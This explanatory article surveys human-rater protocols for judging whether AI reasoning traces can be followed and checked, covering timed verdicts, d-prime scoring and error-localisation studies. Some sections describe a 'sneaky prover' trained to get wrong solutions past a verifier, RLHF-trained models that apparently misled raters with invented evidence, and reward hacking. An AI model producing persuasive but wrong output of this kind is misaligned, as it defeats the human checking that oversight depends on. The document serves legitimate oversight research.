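# Human-rater protocols for judging whether reasoning traces can be followed and checked

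## What it means for a person to follow and check a reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a mathematics problem, the working may contain a first attempt, a check, a change of method and a second attempt. Developers train models to work this way because it raises accuracy on hard problems. People can also inspect the working, and some plans for supervising AI systems depend on that inspection. Researchers use human-rater protocols to test whether people can follow the working and tell good working from bad. These protocols are fixed procedures for showing people a model's output, asking them set questions and scoring the replies.

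A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the form in which a user sees it, which may be a plan, a set of subproblems or a summary. Many open models put the trace between an opening and a closing marker, so Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, could define it as everything before the closing marker and count its tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. In ordinary English prose, a token averages about three quarters of a word, but formulas and code break into more tokens.

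### How long traces run, and who can read them

The length of a reasoning trace depends on the model, the problem and a setting that vendors call reasoning effort. A common benchmark is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that cites the developer's figures, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's response to an AIME 2026 problem grows from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 as the effort setting rises. The developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shows that raising effort from 25 to 100 lifts average accuracy over eight hard benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and makes the output roughly two and a half times as long.

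Other models produce longer traces. The model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) averaged 6,368 tokens on the AIME problems that it and four rivals all solved, and each rival used more than twice as many. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the median trace lengths of six models ranged from 5,700 to 25,400 tokens, or very roughly 4,000 to 19,000 words.

Some reasoning traces are also much longer than the average. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) bought 150 AIME answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort. The median call cost about 4 cents and the most expensive cost 59 cents. Each call asked for a single whole number, so hidden reasoning probably accounts for most of the difference. At low effort, two problems took only 755 and 1,627 tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) capped each call at 128,000 tokens.

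A reasoning trace can be much longer than the answer that follows it. Huang and colleagues show a trace in which Qwen3-32B, an older model, wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line program. A reviewer of that trace would read mostly drafts. The model spent 2,923 tokens revising code and 1,496 choosing a method. The finished function appeared inside the trace, which then continued for another 211 tokens.

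Outsiders cannot read the raw reasoning traces of many leading models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw text and show users what appear to be summaries. Researchers who want complete traces mostly use open-weight models, whose public parameters let anyone run them and record everything they write. Palod and colleagues chose DeepSeek R1 for this reason. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) used Kimi K3 to study wasted reasoning because it was the only model it tested that exposed complete traces. Company staff have better access. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, scored the internal traces of two Gemini models alongside those of three open models.

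The traces available to researchers limit what we can learn from the human studies. The raw traces come mainly from open models, often a generation or more old. Researchers who use a closed model can study only the text it wrote for others to read. Lim and colleagues used GPT-5 this way, and their traces average fewer than four steps.

### Legibility, checkability and faithfulness

Take a small invented problem. A shop cuts the price of a jacket by 20%, then cuts the new price by 10%, and the jacket now costs £72. What did it cost at first? Suppose a model writes:

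> The discounts add up to 30%, so 72 is 70% of the price. 72 ÷ 0.7 = 102.857. That is an odd price for a jacket. The second cut applies to the reduced price, so multiply: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. 72 ÷ 0.72 = 100. The jacket cost £100.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow what a trace says, whether or not it is correct. This trace is highly legible, and the false start does not count against it. Emmons and colleagues state that a confused trace, or one that explores wrong paths, is still legible if a person can follow it. If the model had stopped at £102.86, its answer would have been wrong, but the trace would have been just as legible.

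Checkability is how well a reader can tell from the text whether the reasoning or the answer is right. The answer here is easy to check, because taking 20% off £100 leaves £80, and taking 10% off that leaves £72. But a trace can be checkable without being legible, or the reverse. A trace consisting only of "0.8 × 0.9, hence 100" would puzzle someone who had never met successive discounts, yet that person could still test the 100 against the question. "The maker's list price is £100, so the jacket cost £100" is clear but gives the reader no basis for judging the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues score a related property called coverage, which is whether the trace contains every step that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. A trace with gaps may be hard to check even when each remaining sentence is clear.

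A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. We cannot tell from the jacket trace alone whether it is faithful. The model may have seen the puzzle in training and recalled the 100, or taken the number from a hint in the prompt, and the trace's wording could be identical in either case. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers look for indirect signs instead, for example by planting a hint and seeing whether the trace mentions it. A rater who has only the text cannot run such a test, so raters asked whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer can give only their impressions. A guarantee of faithfulness would not answer the other two questions either, because, as Lim and colleagues note, a faithful trace can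 still leave a user unable to find an error in it.

### Where rater protocols sit among evaluations

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, professionals do their usual work with the explanation in hand. For example, engineers might review a model's software patches before release, and evaluators would then count the bugs the engineers missed. Human-grounded evaluation measures how well people perform a simplified task using the explanation. It is cheaper and can use lay participants. Functionally grounded evaluation computes a formal property of the explanation as a proxy for its usefulness, without human participants.

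Most protocols in this field are human-grounded. Participants judge competition problems or short puzzles, and their judgments have no consequences outside the experiment.

Human raters are needed to test whether a functionally grounded measure tracks legibility. Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, link words that occur in the same sentence. A loop opens when several words have appeared together in pairs but no sentence has yet tied them all together, and it closes when later sentences fill the gap. The measure adds up how many sentences each loop stays open and divides by the average for shuffled versions of the text. Across 48 open-weight models, the more capable ones tended to score as simpler, with a correlation of −0.44. Human mathematics papers also scored as simpler than matched AI-written ones in 93% of pairs. Kapulkin and Kershaw offer more refined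 reasoning as one possible explanation for the gap between the papers, but they say writing style could also explain it, and they had no readers judge the texts. Doshi-Velez and Kim advised relying on such proxies once human studies have validated them.

The scoring method of Emmons and colleagues is harder to classify because its 0-to-4 rubric is worded entirely in terms of what a human could follow, but a language model assigns the scores. Since no person performs the task, the method counts as functionally grounded under the 2017 scheme.

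### Accuracy and legibility in one score

A joint score reports or combines a model's task accuracy and the legibility of its traces. The argument for using one is that tracking only accuracy gives developers a reason to let traces grow, since longer reasoning often produces more correct answers. Legibility alone is also inadequate, because a weak model that explains easy sums could score very well. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about token use, and ask that studies report reasoning tokens alongside correctness.

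Emmons and colleagues come closest in this literature to a joint score for accuracy and legibility by grading only traces that end in a correct answer. Their reason is that a hard task can confuse a model, in which case the legibility score would partly measure ability. Multiplying such a score by accuracy gives the share of tasks that a model solves with a trace people can follow. Suppose model A solves 90% of a test and readers can follow 50% of its correct traces, while model B solves 70% and readers can follow 90%. A scores 45% and B scores 63%. There is good reason to report accuracy and legibility beside the combined score, since it doesn't show which of the two is weak.

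Scoring legibility only on traces that reach correct answers has two drawbacks. A stronger model solves harder problems, which may call for longer traces, so its legibility score could fall merely because it succeeded more often. *Ring-Zero* avoids the equivalent problem for trace length by comparing models only on problems that all of them solved. The second drawback, which seems more serious to me for oversight, is that the score doesn't measure whether readers can recognise a wrong answer.

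### The parts of a protocol

Any protocol must specify who the raters are, what they see, what they are asked, how long they have and what counts as the right response. The study by Palod and colleagues is a useful example because it explains most of its choices.

The experiment's raters were high-school graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who judged problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. They knew enough science to engage with an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems unaided. A rater who can solve a problem alone does not need the trace, so the experiment would measure the rater's own skill. A rater who knew no science would find every explanation equally hard to follow.

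Each rater saw eight problems with the model's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, raters saw each answer alone, with the full raw trace, with a summary of the trace, with an argument for the answer, or with arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so differences in results on those four could not come from raters getting different problems.

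Raters mainly judged whether the answer was correct, but they also reported their confidence, their trust and how helpful they found the explanation. Lim and colleagues also required their raters to identify the step that contained an error, which is harder to get right by luck.

Palod and colleagues expected a session to take about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem, including questionnaires. Other studies set a strict time limit for each verdict. Pay, like time, affects how much effort raters make. Palod and colleagues paid raters $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, to discourage them from accepting or rejecting everything without reading it.

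The right response came from the examination's answer key. That key gives only answers, and a model can reach a right answer through a faulty step. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting a single error into a sound trace, so they knew where the error was. Clarity ratings have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on how far raters agree with one another.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

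Even with a key, the percentage of correct verdicts can be a very misleading score. If 20 of 40 traces are flawed and 20 are sound, a rater who accepts all of them without reading them is right about every sound trace and scores 50%.

Two rates expose the trick. The hit rate is the share of flawed traces that raters flag as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that raters flag as flawed. Four invented raters show how the rates behave:

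| Rater | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Lenient | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Suspicious | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 90% | 40% | 75% |

The lenient and the suspicious rater are equally good at telling flawed traces from sound ones. What differs is how readily they object. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two kinds apart sensitivity, and the leaning towards one verdict bias. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, pictures each trace as leaving the rater with some degree of suspicion. Flawed traces arouse more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the rater flags whatever exceeds a private threshold. Sensitivity is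 the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) for the lenient rater and 1.28 − (−0.25) for the suspicious one, both of which equal 1.53. A common index of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a positive value means reluctance to flag. It is +0.51 for the lenient rater and −0.51 for the suspicious one.

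The formula breaks down at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers usually add a small constant to the counts first. This correctly gives a d′ of zero to raters who accept or reject everything. The formula also assumes that raters' suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and flawed traces. An individual's d′ is very rough when it is based on few verdicts. For example, a participant who judges four wrong answers and four right ones can have only five possible hit rates.

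Papers differ in which verdict they treat as positive. Palod and colleagues count accepting a correct answer as a true positive, so their "recall" is one minus the false-alarm rate as defined here. Their "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. As they point out, a rater could minimise false trust by rejecting everything, so they also report measures that penalise needless rejection.

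Balanced sets are artificial because errors can be much rarer in ordinary use. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at high effort answered all but one of 300 AIME attempts correctly. Someone who accepted every answer unread would score 99.7%. The lenient rater from the table would wrongly flag about 30 of the 299 correct attempts, and the suspicious rater about 120, to catch at most one error. Reviewers who see so few errors would probably also become less willing to object than participants who see errors half the time. A hit rate from a balanced experiment may therefore overstate the share of errors the same people would catch in ordinary use, even if their sensitivity stayed the same.

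## Judging a solution against the clock

Most adults could check almost any piece of school arithmetic in an afternoon, however bad the explanation, so researchers can limit the time to find out whether a solution is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave raters 45 seconds to decide whether each of a model's solutions was correct. A judgement of correctness made within a fixed time limit is a timed verdict. Researchers had timed human judges before, for example in experiments on debates about reading passages. The OpenAI team applied the method to a model's own mathematical working and compared the same model at different stages of training.

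The team wanted to know whether training a model only to reach right answers makes its solutions harder for people to check. What they call legibility is in practice checkability, because they measure it by the accuracy of the raters' verdicts.

### The solutions and the raters

The team used grade-school word problems from a standard collection, each with a single numerical answer. The starting model was from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on written mathematics. The team then trained it further in two ways.

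One method was plain reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question several times. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

The other method, checkability training, added a verifier, a much smaller model with about a thousandth of the larger model's pretraining compute. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, is told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do. The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions so that the same tricks stop fooling it. People judged the solutions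 only after training, so the experiment also tested whether a small model could stand in for a human checker.

Seventy-five contractors judged solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of successive rounds. The team looked for one correct and one incorrect solution for each model and problem, and each contractor saw a balance of the two from every model. Contractors clicked True or False and could not use scratch paper, a calculator, a chatbot or the internet. The team told them to forgive odd language and, if time ran out, to guess from what they had read. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The team collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person, which represent at most about 200 hours of judging in total.

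### Forty-five seconds with a pink frog

In the team's published sample task, a pink frog weighs the same as a blue beetle and a green toad, 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The frog weighs 50 pounds. What is the total weight of a container holding one of each animal, if the container itself weighs 20 pounds?

The rater clicks Start, and the problem and solution appear together. The solution first calculates the bird's weight as 50 − 20 = 30. It then says, oddly, that the frog "is a green toad", so the toad weighs 50, as does the beetle. The snake weighs 50 + 10 = 60. The solution then lists the five weights, repeats the five animals, and works backwards through one long sum: 50 + 20 = 70, then 120, 170, 200 and 260. Each partial result appears twice, once inside double angle brackets. The last line gives 260 with a garbled unit, "ill".

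The right answer is 260, so the rater should click True, but it is hard to read everything in 45 seconds. The problem and solution come to about 250 words, not counting the long sum. An adult who reads ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, and would still be reading the list of weights when the time runs out.

A rater can go faster by ignoring the solution and working out the total in perhaps ten seconds: three animals at 50, one at 60, one at 30, and 20 for the container. The instructions said raters did not need to solve the problem themselves, but nothing prevented them from doing so, so some of the measured accuracy probably comes from their own arithmetic.

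The frog solution also shows why the instruction about language is hard to apply. Most people would overlook "ill" and the use of "toad" for "frog". But when a solution is garbled throughout, a rater has no obvious way to tell language errors from mathematical ones.

### The legibility tax

Raters could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them, but they were slower and less accurate with the correctness-only model's solutions. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on that model's highly optimised solutions. Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text. Their main chart marks human accuracy from 65% to 85%, which would fit a rise in the error rate from somewhat under 20% to roughly 30%. Accuracy fell most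 on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where human raters have the most errors to catch.

Over successive rounds of checkability training, raters became faster and more accurate. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, the accuracy a developer gives up to keep solutions checkable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI states that checkability training achieved half the gain of correctness-only training, so the starting model must have solved about 40%.

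The legibility tax may be lower than that. Kirchner and colleagues had the prover find the answer and justify it to someone else in the same text, which they acknowledge may have reduced the prover's accuracy. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a legible account. They also could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

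Kim and Lee built the two-model version using small open models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then a translator to rewrite each solution into a form that a verifier can check while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. A model trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the original method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

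Kim and Lee ran no human experiment, so it is unknown whether people can check the translations. They left that to future work and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. A timed test would be particularly useful here because the solver is wrong on 43% of the problems and the translator has to keep the wrong answers too. In the formal version of the game, the translator tries to get those wrong answers accepted. Raters might find the resulting translations easier to read and harder to fault. They would also learn little about the original reasoning, since Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's.

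### Weak points in the design

In the OpenAI experiment, raters had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but software compared only the final number with the answer key. If a solution reached the right number through a bad step, a rater who noticed the step and clicked False was marked wrong. This matters most for the correctness-only model, whose late solutions were often unintelligible but still ended in the right number. Rejecting one of those is a reasonable answer to the question raters were asked, but it counts as an error. Kirchner and colleagues report mean accuracy but not separate hit and false-alarm rates, so we can't tell how many of the extra errors were of this kind and how many were wrong solutions that raters accepted, which would be much worse for oversight.

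The choice of problems may also have worked against the more accurate models. In each round, the team dropped about a third of the problems because the 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect, so they could not supply a balanced pair. An accurate model fails mainly on hard problems, so the problems left for it were mostly hard ones. The team broke down its results by how often the model solved each problem, but this helps only partly, because a problem that a strong model solves half the time is harder than one that a weak model solves half the time.

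The team also removed four raters whose results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which for someone with about 210 balanced verdicts means getting fewer than about 57% right. Removing them changes the average only slightly. If the four scored 50% and the other 71 averaged 80%, keeping them would lower the mean to 78.4%. The comparison between models should barely change, since each rater saw solutions from all of them. We don't know why the four did so badly. Raters were paid for completing tasks whether or not their verdicts were right, so these four may have clicked through without reading. But they may also have tried conscientiously and been unable to check a solution in 45 seconds, in which case a study of human legibility should include them.

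The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues state in their abstract that people became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on. This claim rests on an earlier pilot in which ten raters had one minute per solution and worked through the training rounds in order over a month. The team suspects that learning or fatigue affected the data. Learning would have made the measured decline smaller than the true one, while fatigue could account for all of it. The pilot also found no significant change in accuracy when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, but the fixed order could have hidden an improvement. The main experiment avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and capping hours, but it left out the sneaky solutions.

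### What a time limit measures

People can trade speed for accuracy, and psychologists describe the trade with a curve. A person's sensitivity, d′, stays at zero for a moment while they take in the material, then climbs, and finally levels off at the best they can do. A common form of the curve is

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)), for t greater than δ

where λ is the ceiling, δ is the initial delay and τ sets how slowly the person approaches the ceiling. An experiment with one time limit measures a single point on this curve.

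Imagine two solutions in equally clear prose, one ten times as long as the other. Let both have a ceiling of 2.5 and a delay of 10 seconds, with τ at 20 seconds for the short solution and 200 seconds for the long one. The last two columns show how often an unbiased rater would be right if half of the solutions of each length were flawed:

| Time limit | d′, short solution | d′, long solution | Correct, short | Correct, long |
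|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 2.07 | 0.40 | 85% | 58% |
| 10 minutes | 2.50 | 2.37 | 89% | 88% |

With a 45-second limit, the long solution looks far less checkable than the short one, but with a ten-minute limit the difference is very small. The short limit is appropriate for estimating what a busy reviewer would catch, and the long one for testing whether the text contains enough to support a sound verdict. In the OpenAI experiment, the correctness-only model's late solutions were both longer and stranger than the starting model's. Because the experiment used only one time limit, it cannot show how much of the lost accuracy came from length and how much from obscurity.

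Kirchner and colleagues also measured how long raters took to reach a correct verdict. This provides some of the missing information, but raters had at most 45 seconds, and the average leaves out every wrong verdict, including those from raters who ran out of time and guessed wrong. The average therefore probably understates how much longer raters needed for the difficult solutions.

No single time limit suits texts of very different lengths. Forty-five seconds is tight for the frog problem and is enough to read only 2% or 3% of a 10,000-token trace. Researchers could set the limit in proportion to length, but then models would not be penalized for needlessly long solutions. A more informative experiment would give different raters different limits for the same solutions and report how the results change with the limit. That multiplies the number of judgements needed, which may be why the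 main studies have used one limit per task.

### A few minutes per answer

Longer time limits do not necessarily protect raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' verdicts on a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model towards outputs that people approve of, usually through a second model or rule that imitates their approval. Raters had three minutes for one task and ten for another. The outputs were short arguments and computer programs, so the study bears on reasoning traces only indirectly.

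In the three-minute task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with an argument for it. In the ten-minute task, ten engineering and computer science students judged whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Unlike the OpenAI contractors, these raters earned more for correct verdicts. They stated their confidence on a five-point scale, and a rating above 50% counted as accepting the output.

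Wen and colleagues report how often raters accepted a wrong output. Subtracting that from 100% gives the hit rate:

| Task | Limit | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, reward built for the task | 3 min | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passage, general-purpose reward | 3 min | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
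| Programs | 10 min | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, raters did worse than chance, which suggests that the arguments misled them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training than before.

Raters worked at least as long after training as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both times and averaging 558 seconds on programs, up from 540. But a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes raters had to skim and rely on the model's argument, which sometimes included invented evidence. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The passage results therefore show how far a persuasive argument can mislead readers who lack the time to check it against the source, but not how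 the same readers would do with half an hour.

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code, and these tests tended to be few and simple. In one example, the post-RLHF model's wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure let raters find the error easily. A timed verdict on a program can therefore depend more on the quality of the rater's quick tests than on how well the rater understands the code.

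In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the study's account of where the misleading outputs came from. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that, they argue, made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version, they add that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The critique seriously weakens the case that ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs. It has less bearing on the finding that raters accepted many wrong answers, even with several minutes per item and money at stake.

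## Finding a known error

A rater who works out the answer independently, as people could with the pink frog problem, can reject a flawed solution without finding the mistake. To test whether raters can follow a trace closely enough to catch a mistake, researchers ask them to point it out, so the researchers need traces whose mistakes they already know.

### Making the flawed traces

The usual method starts from a trace that is known to be correct. Suppose a cyclist rides 18 km at 12 km/h, rests for 20 minutes, then rides 10 km at 15 km/h, and the question is how long the trip takes:

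> 1. 18 km at 12 km/h takes an hour and a half, or 90 minutes.
> 2. With the 20-minute rest, that makes 110 minutes.
> 3. 10 km at 15 km/h takes two thirds of an hour, or 40 minutes.
> 4. 110 + 40 = 150, so the trip takes 150 minutes.

The researcher then changes one step. Writing 45 instead of 40 in step 3 creates a calculation error. Saying the rest lasted 30 minutes creates a false premise, and leaving it out creates an omission. The researcher usually has to adjust the later steps too, because if step 3 now ends in 45 but step 4 still adds 40, a rater can spot the mismatch without checking the division.

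A language model can write the errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn correct solutions into 1,800 wrong ones, each with one type of error in one step. They used nine types, including miscounting, wrong units and missing steps. Three people checked a sample of 180 and found that 92.5% met the instructions exactly. Because some edits fail, they need checking by hand. If an edit accidentally leaves the step correct or adds a second error, a careful rater's correct answer will be marked wrong. Lim and colleagues checked all their flawed traces by hand.

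Researchers then mix flawed and sound traces and ask raters whether each trace has an error, which step it is in and what type it is. Identifying the step, called error localisation, is a stricter test than judging whether the trace has an error. A rater who knows that a four-step trace has a flawed step but guesses which one is right only a quarter of the time. Noticing that the final answer is wrong is also not enough to locate the error.

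The sound traces are included to identify raters who object to everything. Asking raters to locate the error doesn't fully do this, because a rater who always picks the most doubtful-looking step will often be right if every trace contains an error.

### The same solution in six formats

Lim and colleagues used this task to test whether the format of a solution affects how well people check it. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats. The first two were a direct answer and plain step-by-step reasoning. The third, self-consistency, took the majority answer from several sampled solutions. In Plan-and-Solve, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In Least-to-Most, it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. In Buffer of Thoughts, it filled in a stored template for that kind of problem.

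The researchers kept 27 problems on which all six formats reached the right answer: nine school arithmetic problems, nine questions that required combining facts from several passages, and nine logic or symbol puzzles. The traces averaged 3.8 steps. For the error task, they used three problems of each kind. They put errors into all six formats of the arithmetic problems and puzzles, but only into the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts versions of the passage questions, where they could alter a fact without altering the passages. This produced 42 flawed traces.

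The 50 participants were recruited in university classes. Each checked one problem in each of the six formats, and some of the solutions they saw contained an error. They could mark a step as wrong or answer "No error" or "I cannot determine". The 95% intervals below, calculated from the published counts, show the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with each count.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Right step, when the rater named one | 95% interval | Sound traces flagged | 95% interval |
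|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 78–99% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 2–24% |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 71–97% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 9–40% |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 58–84% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 7–20% |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 41–77% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 4–31% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 37–76% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 9–38% |
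| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 33–71% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7–37% |

Raters flagged 92% to 96% of flawed traces, depending on the format, so a study that asked only for verdicts would have found the six formats about equally checkable. The formats differed more when raters had to name the step containing the error. With Plan-and-Solve, they flagged 23 of 24 flawed traces but found the error in only 12, possibly because a quantity can appear in both the plan and its execution, so raters may notice a problem but pick the wrong place.

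The localisation percentages slightly overstate how often raters found the error, because they exclude raters who missed it or chose "I cannot determine". Across all flawed traces, raters found the faulty step in 88% of those using plain reasoning, 73% of those using Least-to-Most and 50% of those using Plan-and-Solve. The gap between plain reasoning and Plan-and-Solve is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts), but the gap between plain reasoning and Least-to-Most could easily be.

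The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence. Lim and colleagues note that the Least-to-Most rate is about 2.7 times the plain rate, but the difference is five verdicts against two, and the same test gives a p of about 0.24. The sound traces in each format also came from a different mix of problems. Everyone who got a passage question saw the plain version without an error. If a third of the participants got one, those questions account for about 17 of the 26 sound plain traces and a smaller share of the sound Least-to-Most traces. The type of problem may therefore explain some of the difference in false alarms.

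The high hit rates would probably be lower for people who read only a single trace. Participants saw the same problem in six versions, so by the third or fourth they probably knew the solution and could find an error by comparison. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

Localisation is hard to interpret in the direct-answer format because a direct answer has little or no reasoning where raters could find an error. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to this format.

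Raters were much worse at naming the type of error. Of the 109 times they found the right step, they chose the right type only 43 times, and for Plan-and-Solve they never did. Overlap between the categories may explain this as much as the raters' ability does. If a trace gives the cyclist's rest as 30 minutes and adds it correctly, a rater could reasonably call that a wrong assumption, but might also call the resulting total a wrong calculation.

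### Preferred formats

At the end of the session, participants chose the format they found most helpful overall. Plan-and-Solve got 13 votes, plain reasoning and Least-to-Most 11 each, Buffer of Thoughts 7, the direct answer 3 and self-consistency none. Another 5 people saw no difference. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format but one of the worst for finding the faulty step, and Lim and colleagues conclude that preference and checking performance do not match.

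Participants' opinions did diverge from their results for Plan-and-Solve, but its lead over plain reasoning was only two votes. Their opinions were closer to their results on more specific questions. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 chose plain reasoning, 9 chose Least-to-Most and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. When asked which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, Least-to-Most led plain reasoning by 13 votes to 10, and raters localised errors best on these two formats. It is safer to conclude that a general question about helpfulness is a poor substitute for testing people, and that asking about the particular task helps somewhat.

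### Ordinary text against interactive displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues compared displays in a larger experiment in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025). They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four whose average times were implausibly short or long. Each participant saw ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, all in the same display format, with no time limit. The solutions had four to seven steps, and the errors came from the GPT-4 set that Li and colleagues built.

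One group read ordinary text. The three interactive displays showed the reasoning as highlighted steps, as lines of pseudo-code with a panel of variables, or as a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as links. All three also had a summary of the problem beside the reasoning, a different colour for each variable, and playback buttons.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
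|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Each interactive display significantly outperformed ordinary text on both verdicts and localisation, but the three interactive groups did not differ significantly from one another on verdicts. No pair of displays differed significantly in time, and the differences were small compared with the standard deviation of around 40 seconds within each group. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same statistic, so at least two of these results are probably mistakes, and the comparisons between pairs of displays are more informative.

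The verdict scores have a more serious problem because nine of each participant's ten solutions were flawed. Someone who called all ten incorrect without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. An interactive display could therefore raise the score by helping people see errors or by making them more suspicious. Each participant saw only one sound solution, so each group gave only about 31 verdicts on sound solutions, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

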